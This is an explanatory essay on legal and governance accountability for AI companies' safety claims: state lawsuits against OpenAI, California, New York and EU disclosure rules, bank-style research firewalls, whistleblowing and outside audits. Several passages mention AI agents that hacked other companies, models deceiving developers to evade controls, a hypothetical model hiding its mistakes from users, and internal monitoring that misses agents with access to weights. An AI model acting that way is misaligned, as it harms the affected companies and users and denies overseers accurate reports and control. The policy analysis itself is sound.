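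Florida's complaint against OpenAI opens with a picture of the company's parental controls page, which carries the words "Built with safety in mind," and the Attorney General's reply, "Not so," according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers about safety in three main ways:

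1. OpenAI assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, partly by describing safety as "core to our mission," although it knew the chatbot often gave false or dangerous information.
2. It represented that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while undermining safety in pursuit of profit.
3. It failed to warn people about dangers such as encouragement of self-harm and violence, addiction and cognitive decline, especially in children.

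The state also says OpenAI misled people about how reliable ChatGPT is, and misled them by having it talk as if it were human. It cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and objects that they don't mention the chatbot's mistakes. The suit also alleges unfair practices, collection of young children's data and negligence, none of which requires proof of a false statement.

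The first accusation is the broadest and, on its own, probably the easiest for OpenAI to defend against. A company can call safety core to its mission and still sell a dangerous product, and a judge may well regard the phrase as puffery. Telling parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers is closer to a promise about the product.

The accusation about testing is more promising for Florida because it involves dates and procedures. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of testing into one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time, and one employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Much of this comes from press reports, so Florida will need witnesses or internal records to prove it. The state will also need to identify what OpenAI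 told consumers about its testing, since rushing a test is not by itself a deceptive statement.

Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes." The complaint treats this as proof that the company had known of the danger for years. OpenAI could answer that it had disclosed the danger publicly, but the legal test is what would mislead a reasonable consumer, and very few parents choosing an app for a teenager read technical reports. A warning in a technical report may therefore do little to protect a company that gives its customers only reassurance.

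OpenAI might also argue that a mission statement or research paper isn't advertising. Nike made a similar argument after a California activist sued over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Many of the statements were in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities, and Nike said it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to influence buyers. The US Supreme Court declined to settle the question, and Nike paid $1.5 million to end the case. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that decision, but by its logic a sales claim isn't protected as debate just because a company puts it in an essay on AI policy.

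### Eight more states, and OpenAI's answer

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Like Florida, the states say OpenAI has misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also cite the rogue agents that hacked into other companies, and that Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse."

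The states want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some of their demands go well beyond advertising. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. It would be a big step for a state judge to order that under a deceptive trade practices law.

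OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It added that no system is perfect, and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July hacking incident. It also asked for industry-wide policies. The teen version may help OpenAI argue that no court order is necessary, but it can't make an earlier statement true. "Industry-leading" sounds like a factual claim, but a court might treat it as puffery.

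OpenAI has given a fuller legal defense in private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. Neither argument addresses the claim that OpenAI deceived its customers, because that claim depends on what the company said, not on what ChatGPT told the gunman.

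Florida's case against OpenAI has gone furthest, but the dispute so far has mostly been about which court should hear it. In July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the judge sent it back, on the ground that a state consumer claim does not belong in federal court merely because it relies on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The decision did not address whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

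On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, from serving minors in Florida and from developing new models without independent guardrails. Florida argues in the motion that OpenAI itself asked governments to "tie them to the mast," and Attorney General James Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Executives who call for regulation in general may not have expected a prosecutor to cite those calls to seek a particular order against their own company.

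Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users in the state, the maximum would be $10 billion. A judge is unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility helps explain why companies settle. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social networks.

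### What companies have to disclose

Laws against deception mostly cover what a company chooses to say. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act also require companies to report some things they might prefer to keep private.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. In the transparency report for each new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they are using internally. The public doesn't see these summaries.

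SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of the harm described in Florida's complaint, such as a chatbot encouraging one person's suicide, is therefore outside the law's main rules.

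Incident reporting has a similar limit. Companies must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 apparently injured nobody, and Anthropic concluded that its models had not tried to evade oversight. Anthropic may therefore not have had to report the incidents to California under the law's wording.

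Pao and colleagues explain that New York's amended RAISE Act will require much the same public documents from January 1, 2027. Companies will also have to send regulators confidential summaries of their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The Act expressly prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these confidential reports, which is important because journalists and researchers can't check them for errors.

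In the EU, companies give most of the information to the regulator. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks," protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies can follow it to show that they are complying. Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model, but needs to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

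| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones |
| Public | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Regulator only | Risks from internal use; incident reports | Risk assessment summaries; incident reports | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
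| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets; details that would harm public safety, cybersecurity or national security | Much the same | Commercially sensitive details; anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
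| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a company that redacts its public documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore learn slightly more than they would from an unexplained redaction, though companies can still withhold a great deal as trade secrets.

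For a company as large as Anthropic, the European fine could be much larger than California's. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. A European fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The European fine can apply to a company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, as well as to one that fails to do the safety work.

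### Enforcement so far

The most prominent accusations under SB 53 have come from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained about OpenAI's missing risk assessments. In February 2026, the group also said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

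That dispute shows a weakness in SB 53. The law makes a company follow its own framework, but the company wrote the framework and can claim to know best what it means. The Midas Project can't take the matter to court itself, and California's Attorney General could decline to sue without explaining why.

New York can't penalize anyone under the RAISE Act until 2027. In the EU, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and it is unlikely to act quickly. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

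Companies can also challenge disclosure laws as forced speech. xAI sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Pao and colleagues report that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. xAI appealed. The same reasoning would help California defend SB 53, but less strongly, because consumers are less likely to choose a chatbot based on its risk of causing a catastrophe.

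Congress could also override the state laws. After the Senate removed a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. In his second essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei was still discussing what a future federal law should do about state rules.

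SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much more vulnerable to federal pre-emption than Florida's suit, because politicians who want to override state AI laws have mostly targeted rules written specifically for AI. The 2025 proposal exempted laws that apply to AI in the same way as to everything else, such as an ordinary ban on deceiving customers. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides part of Florida's case, especially the part about children's data.

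### When two statements don't match

Even if regulators rarely act, other people can use compulsory reports in lawsuits. Pao and colleagues describe a "dual misrepresentation risk," in which a company that describes its safeguards differently to a regulator and to investors may be liable under the AI law, under securities or consumer law, or under both. They are lawyers who advise companies on such matters, so they have something to gain from making the risk sound serious, but they base the argument on a case that has already gone badly for a company.

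In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and didn't mention the dragging. Federal and state rules required a full account. The public learned about the dragging after California suspended the company's permit, and investors sued. In March 2025 a federal judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that the differences were enough to let the investors proceed with claims that the company had knowingly misled them.

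The judge also accepted Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless", because investors would understand it to mean that nobody sat behind the wheel, but did not accept "Level 4 autonomy". Engineers have a published definition of Level 4, and the investors could argue that the cars fell short of it. AI companies take a similar risk when they use a term from a statute.

In an invented example, a company publishes a transparency report on March 1 saying that its model's safeguards blocked 460 of 500 requests (92%) for help with biological weapons. The report says the test was only in English. On March 20 the chief executive tells investors, "Our safeguards stop all dangerous biology requests, in every market we serve." In May a newspaper gets the model to answer such requests in Portuguese, and the company's shares fall from $100 to $88.

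The report makes the investors' case much easier because it shows that the executive's statement was false when he made it. Forty requests had got through, and nobody had tested other languages. If he had read the report, that also suggests he knew the statement was false. Investors who bought at $100 could seek up to $12 a share. Customers might sue if the company had made the same claim to them, and California could seek a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

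Without the report, the investors might never have seen the company's test results. Under US law, people who sue for securities fraud usually can't demand internal documents until a judge decides that their complaint is specific enough, and it is hard to write a specific complaint about a test that hasn't been published.

Two statements can also conflict even when nobody has lied. Suppose the same company tells customers that it had "no critical safety incidents" this year. That may be true under California's legal definition, which requires an injury or something comparable, even if one of the company's models broke into a hospital's computers and read the patients' records. A customer who doesn't know that definition will reasonably think nothing serious happened.

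### More accurate, or just vaguer?

The chief executive in the example could have avoided legal trouble by saying either that the safeguards blocked 92% of requests in an English-language test or that the company takes biological misuse extremely seriously. Only the first statement is informative about how well the safeguards work.

Pao and colleagues' advice partly encourages the second approach. They tell companies to document the basis for every claim about AI, which should improve accuracy. But they also recommend looking for words such as "all," "every" and "fully," and using plain, nontechnical language that is harder to measure against a legal definition. They point out that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. A company that followed all of this advice would make fewer false promises, but it would probably also make fewer promises that anyone could test.

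Research on ordinary securities suits suggests that the threat of a suit affects disclosure differently from the experience of being sued. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied legal changes that made it easier or harder for shareholders to sue, and found that companies published more earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit rose. One likely reason is that revealing bad news early lowers a company's legal risk. But Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied more than 800 companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures, and found that they provided less information afterwards. Earnings are also easier to report than safety, because they are measured in dollars and the company eventually has to announce the actual figure.

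SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague in the compulsory documents too. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, so it may be safer to promise less or to write "may consider" instead of "will." Many frameworks were already that cautious before the law took effect, so SB 53 can't be the only cause. The law requires a summary of each risk assessment but does not specify how many questions a test should have, whether to include a comparison with human experts, or what result would count as dangerous. A company can probably comply with a few pages that contain little detail.

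The new laws are likely to do more good than harm to accuracy. A company that releases a new frontier model and says nothing about catastrophic risk now breaks the law in California, whereas before 2026 it mostly risked criticism. Once it has published a specific figure, it can't safely tell investors a more favorable story. If advertisements and earnings calls become blander as a result, outsiders don't lose much, because those were never good places to learn about a model's dangers. It would be worse if researchers stopped volunteering awkward findings that no law requires them to disclose, for fear of seeing them in a complaint like Florida's. Legislators could make that less likely by specifying in more detail what a transparency report must contain, so that disclosure of the most useful facts didn't depend on a company's willingness to take a legal risk.

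Pao and colleagues' first recommendation is that the staff responsible for AI compliance, securities disclosure and communications put every statement about AI through a shared review. This is a sensible way to avoid contradictions, but it would also give the people who look after the share price and the company's image a say in how researchers describe a dangerous model.

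## Can safety reporting be separated from sales and investor relations inside a company?

Until 2003, Wall Street banks let their investment bankers influence what their research analysts published. American regulators made ten of the banks stop that year, and economists have since compared the analysts' work from before and after the change. These reforms are the closest precedent for a firewall inside an AI company, because the banks still stood to profit from good news afterward.

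### The conflict at the banks

A large investment bank employs analysts, who tell investors which shares to buy or sell. It also employs bankers, who earn fees by selling companies' new shares and arranging mergers. A company is less likely to hire the bankers if the bank's analyst has told investors to avoid the company's shares.

GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes regulators' allegations that bankers helped decide analysts' pay, that analysts joined sales pitches, and that bankers implicitly promised prospective clients favorable research. At one point during the internet boom, analysts were issuing 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell." *Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production* (Piorkowski, 2024) recounts that New York's attorney general also found that Merrill Lynch analysts had described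 companies differently in private than in public, especially if the companies were banking clients.

Ten banks settled in April 2003 and two more in 2004, and together they paid more than $1.4 billion. According to the SEC's *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the limits on contact with bankers were meant to keep analysts from acting as "marketer or cheerleader" for the bankers' deals. The Alabama Securities Commission's *Addendum A* (2023) reproduces the terms, which included these:

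- **Supervision.** Analysts and bankers had separate bosses, up to a senior executive with no direct responsibility for banking. Senior management set the research budget without the bankers' input.
- **Pay.** Bankers had no say in analysts' pay, which could not depend on banking revenue. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of how good and accurate the research was.
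- **Contact.** Bankers could ask for an analyst's views only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present. Analysts could not help to win banking business.
- **Publication.** A bank that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report explaining why. The first page of every report had to warn readers of the conflict of interest, in type no smaller than the main text.

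One financial link remained, because analysts' pay could still rise with the revenue of the bank as a whole.

### What happened afterwards

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), by Larocque and two colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that the settlement worked. It compares analysts' recommendations from 1998 to 2009 with the median recommendation for the same stock. Before the settlement, analysts were too optimistic about companies that did business with their bank. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks that had settled, and it had disappeared by 2009. It persisted at other large banks, although new industry-wide rules imposed many of the same requirements.

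The twelve banks had stricter rules than the others, but they had also paid heavy penalties, suffered public disgrace and hired outside monitors, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these differences. Larocque attributes the improvement to the higher expected cost of publishing biased research. Larocque also found that the remaining bias came from analysts who had worked at the banks before the settlement, and found none among their replacements. An AI company that adopted a firewall voluntarily would be more like the banks that regulators didn't punish, so it would probably improve less.

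Most other studies also found less optimism, though some of the change began before the rules took effect. The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations started falling in mid-2000 and had reached 3 to 1 by June 2003. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Studies disagreed about whether forecasts became more accurate, and officials at one investment firm told GAO that research was now more independent but not necessarily better. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports that a study about twenty years after the settlement found better recommendations for professional investors but not for ordinary ones.

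The reforms also made research jobs less attractive. A Cato Institute brief by Yuyan Guan and colleagues reports that the median analyst's bonus at one big bank fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. The share of star analysts leaving investment banks' research departments rose from 5.1% to 11.8%, but there was no similar rise at firms that did little or no investment banking. Share prices had reacted more to the departed stars' reports than they did to their replacements' reports, so investors probably lost useful information. As research departments shrank, many small and medium-sized companies lost some or all of their analyst coverage, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014).

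AI companies' safety teams also depend on money from the rest of the business. If a firewall made their reports less useful to the company, executives might cut their budgets. The reports that outsiders received would then be more independent but cover fewer dangers.

One of the settlement's checks seems to have achieved little. A committee at each bank had to review large changes in analysts' price targets (predictions of a share's future price) before publication. UBS defined "large" as 10% or more, and its analysts then made fewer changes above 10% and more just below it. Piorkowski found signs of the same behavior at two other banks. The reviews delayed reports, with little evidence that they made the targets less optimistic. Similarly, if an AI company sent only "high" risk findings to its board, its staff might rate more findings "medium."

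In 2025, the SEC consented to end the settlement's remaining terms, subject to court approval, partly because FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had adopted its own rule in 2015 (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). That rule, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, still forbids bankers to approve research before publication or punish an analyst for an unfavorable report. It allows a company covered by a report to check the facts in a draft, but nothing else. Larocque found that industry-wide rules did little, which is some reason for concern, but her data ended six years before this rule began.

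### Medical and sales staff at drug companies

Drug companies send doctors both sales representatives, who promote drugs, and medical science liaisons, who discuss the research. *Promoting Best Practices for Medical Science Liaisons* (Theron, Britland and colleagues, 2021) recommends that liaisons have no sales targets and report to the medical department. The liaison should normally leave a joint meeting if it turns commercial, and the sales representative should leave if it turns to uses that regulators have not approved, because the company may not promote those uses.

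This separation is far from complete. Liaisons may tell sales colleagues which experts they plan to visit, and some companies have created jobs that combine the two roles. Theron and colleagues work for drug companies, and they offer professional advice rather than evidence that the separation works.

Separate job titles for liaisons and sales representatives evidently did not stop improper sales information in Japan's pharmaceutical industry. *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan* reports that investigations found such information about 39 drugs in 2016, 52 in 2017 and 64 in 2018. Inspectors may have looked harder each year, and the figures don't distinguish liaisons from sales representatives.

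Senate Finance Committee staff found that American drug companies also used grants for doctors' education to expand the market for their products. The companies later took steps to separate grant-making from marketing. The US health department's inspector general, in guidance published in the Federal Register (2003), treats research as questionable if marketers started it or the company's scientists never reviewed it. When an AI company compares its model with a rival's, readers could ask whether marketers started the comparison and whether the company's scientists reviewed it. A safety test that the sales team commissioned deserves more suspicion than one that researchers had planned anyway.

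### Who can stop a release?

Independence matters most when a safety report gives a company a reason not to release a model. The five best-known American developers have very different arrangements for that situation, at least on paper:

| Company | Who can delay a release | Who approves safety reports | Do the approvers gain from a higher share price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
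| OpenAI | Management; the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Management, with advice from an internal safety group | Mostly yes, though Sam Altman received no shares in the 2025 restructuring |
| Google DeepMind | Its own and Google's executives | Councils of senior staff | Yes, through Alphabet shares |
| Meta | Senior executives, and ultimately Mark Zuckerberg | Senior executives | Yes |
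| xAI | Its executives, and ultimately Elon Musk | Company management | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has real power, but it is slow to take effect. The directors whom the trustees choose could replace the chief executive, but the trustees cannot directly stop an imminent model launch. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the share sale, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would give them most of the votes needed for such a change.

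Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors put safety ahead of profit but leaves them a lot of discretion over when to do so. The share sale gave the company many more owners who may prefer profit. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics think this will test the company's priorities. Olson (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that Anthropic seems to want investors' money without giving them much say. Limiting investors' say shields the founders from pressure to release a model, but it also makes safety depend heavily on the founders, whose own wealth is largely in the company's shares.

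OpenAI has the strongest formal power to stop a release. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let this go ahead on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
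- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release.
- The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove those directors.

The first condition goes beyond a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, and the agreement required only two directors who did not. The Foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth about $130 billion, to fund its charitable work. Its committee members may own no shares, but an unpopular decision could still reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by billions of dollars.

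The committee depends on staff and executives to tell it what is wrong. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence that the committee would overrule management.

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. It spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, and in 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Meta set up an Oversight Board in 2020 that can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta can therefore give outsiders binding authority, but the board has no power over the release of AI models. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the following year.

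### Can employees contradict the company?

Trustees and committees often learn of problems from employees, and sometimes the public does too. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

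Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism. It said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns, and called some of the wording unclear. Former employees replied that the wording had been quite explicit. That October, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement existed. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month.

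Other companies have also restricted criticism. In 2025 Meta used a non-disparagement agreement to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. The same year, Benjamin De Kraker left xAI after publicly ranking its unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models at coding. He said xAI had claimed the post revealed confidential information and told him to delete it or lose his job. The post gave his opinion of the model's performance, not its safety, but a researcher at xAI might reasonably wonder what would happen to a colleague who questioned a safety claim.

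Employees may also stay quiet even when no contract requires it. Former Anthropic employees told Olson that staff felt unable to question the company line. Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton's public support for Jacob Coxon suggests more freedom, but they were agreeing that AI is very dangerous, which Anthropic often says. An employee publicly arguing that a particular system card was misleading would be better evidence of that freedom.

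California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. AI developers can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and tell the company's directors about the reports at least quarterly. A salesperson who noticed a false claim would have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law, and SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to a newspaper.

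Securities law protects more kinds of employees, but it mainly covers fraud. Employees of a listed company, such as Anthropic since November, can report suspected fraud against shareholders to their managers or the authorities, and can sue if the company punishes them for it. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10–30% of the money. No company, listed or not, may use a contract to stop people from contacting the SEC. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done this.

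None of these laws clearly covers the most ordinary disagreement, in which a researcher thinks a summary is technically accurate but far too reassuring. The company may have broken no law, and in most American states it could fire the researcher for criticizing the summary on social media.

In December 2020, Google told the researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru then left the company. Google said she had resigned, but she said Google had fired her. Reuters later reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone.

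In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing it. That December, Wired reported that an OpenAI economist had quit, complaining that the company's economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI disputed this too. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because the company has the drafts and the comments on them. A rule that let reviewers correct errors but not adjust the tone would have helped in each case only if someone had recorded who requested each change.

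### What a firewall would look like

The banks' settlement suggests a design for AI companies, with some changes. The central idea is to separate the power to describe a model from the power to release it. The chief executive would still decide whether to launch, but could not change the safety report. Companies have already adopted a few parts of this:

| Rule | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|
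| A head of safety reporting signs the report and answers to a board committee, which alone can dismiss them | Partial: Anthropic's experts draft risk reports, but the chief executive approves them; an OpenAI committee outside management oversees safety but does not write the reports |
| Communications, sales and investor relations staff can point out factual errors but cannot edit findings | Apparently no published rule at any of the five |
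| The company records every change after the first full draft, and who asked for it | Partial: Anthropic publishes old versions of its safety policy, but not drafts of its reports |
| Publication dates do not depend on what suits a product launch | Partial: Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months |
| The authors' pay does not depend on sales | Apparently no published rule for authors; Anthropic's trustees are financially disinterested |
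| A company that stops reporting a test explains why | Some explanations in individual system cards, but apparently no general rule |

Suppose a researcher's draft says that a model hid its mistakes from users in 30 of 100 trials, and a communications manager wants to replace this with "in rare cases." The manager could point out an error in the number but could not soften the wording. A lawyer could remove details that would help an attacker, but the published report would say that details had been removed and why. The board committee would see the record of all these requests, and an outside auditor could inspect it later.

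Different safety documents need different timetables. A system card should come out no later than the model, as California law already requires for the transparency report. Broader risk reports should follow a fixed calendar, so that executives can't postpone a bad one until after a share sale. Incident reports need a deadline that runs from the day the company discovers the incident. The banks' rules also imposed periods of silence around share sales, but copying those could leave users unaware of a danger.

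A company could base safety researchers' bonuses on whether outside testers reproduce their results and whether later incidents contradict their conclusions. This would be harder than it was for stock analysts, whose forecasts anyone can compare with share prices. A correct warning about a rare catastrophe may not be confirmed for years, if ever, so the company would have to judge much of the work by its methods, as a scientific journal does.

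In the autumn of 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would have internal safety teams. The board of one of these companies could have its team produce these reports, as long as the team didn't answer to a product executive. A company that wrote the rules into its published safety framework would also make them partly enforceable under SB 53.

### Would it work?

Staff who own shares would still have a reason to prefer good news. If a researcher owned $5 million of Anthropic stock and wrote an alarming report that cut the price by 4%, the researcher would lose $200,000. Some people told GAO that a similar conflict remained at the banks, because analysts knew that a negative rating could reduce their firm's profits and therefore their own pay. Yet bias fell sharply at the twelve banks, so indirect financial interests evidently don't make a firewall useless.

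The problem is probably worse at a company that sells only AI. A report that stopped Anthropic's best model could affect its whole business, whereas one analyst's opinion of one client barely affects a big bank's share price. Such a company could pay the few people who sign safety reports in cash and have them sell their shares on a fixed schedule. Doing this for every safety researcher would cost more and might drive good people to competitors. It could also limit trading around publication, as banks do for analysts, so that nobody profits from knowing a report's findings early.

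A firewall could also isolate safety researchers, and this risk is harder to solve. Besides describing models, safety researchers help train them, fix their faults and argue against dangerous decisions. If the firewall kept them out of the meetings where executives plan a model, they might write an independent report about a problem they could have prevented. Talented people may also leave a job that has less money and influence, as star analysts left the banks.

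The banks' rules partly dealt with this. Analysts could give their views on a proposed deal to the committee reviewing it, and had to have a chance to do so without the bankers in the room. An AI company could similarly give its head of safety reporting the right to address the board before every major release. Most safety researchers could keep working with product teams, and only the smaller group that writes and signs the reports would need strict separation. Even when separated from sales, that group would depend on the other researchers for information, and pride in their work may make them reluctant to report that their safeguards failed.

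Safety teams can also lose influence without being isolated. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no firewall around it and still struggled to get computing power. A protected budget might have helped it more than attending product meetings.

A company should have only one version of the facts, and some lawyers would object that separate teams will contradict one another, as Cruise's statements to regulators and the public did. The shared review that Pao and colleagues recommend can make the messages consistent, but it can do this by making the safety report vaguer instead of making the advertisement more accurate.

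A firewall could require the safety team to finish its findings without help from the people who write advertisements, speeches or investor documents. Those people would then have to check their work against the findings. Executives could still publicly disagree with the safety team's judgement, as long as they didn't misstate its results. Customers and investors might find the disagreement unsettling, but they would know more than if the company had settled it in private.

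## Can independent auditors settle which safety claims are true?

Even with a firewall, a company's own staff still describe its models. An independent audit brings in outsiders who see some of the company's private evidence and reach their own conclusions. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let such outsiders work inside their offices, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. Auditors can settle many disputes about what a company did, but they are much less able to settle whether a model will stay under control, because nobody has a reliable way to measure that yet.

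### What an audit adds to a published report

Suppose a company writes in a risk report that it monitors all the work its AI agents do internally. Readers can't check this themselves, but an auditor could ask for the logs and find that the monitoring covered 97% of the work and missed the agents with access to the company's model weights.

The auditor then needs a standard to judge this by. The company would pass under a rule that required 95% coverage, but fail badly under one that required monitoring of every agent that can reach the weights. Finally, the auditor writes the conclusion, so the company can't describe the gap as "near-complete coverage."

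An audit needs private evidence, an agreed standard and an independent conclusion. Academics who test a model after it goes on sale reach their own conclusions but can't see how the company trained it. An expert with full access but no agreed standard can offer only an informed opinion, and much of the outside work on AI risk so far has been of this kind.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the most detailed plan for improvement. They define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous check, by outsiders with deep and secure access to private information, of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction and self-harm. They also want auditors to examine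 the whole company, including how executives make safety decisions, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

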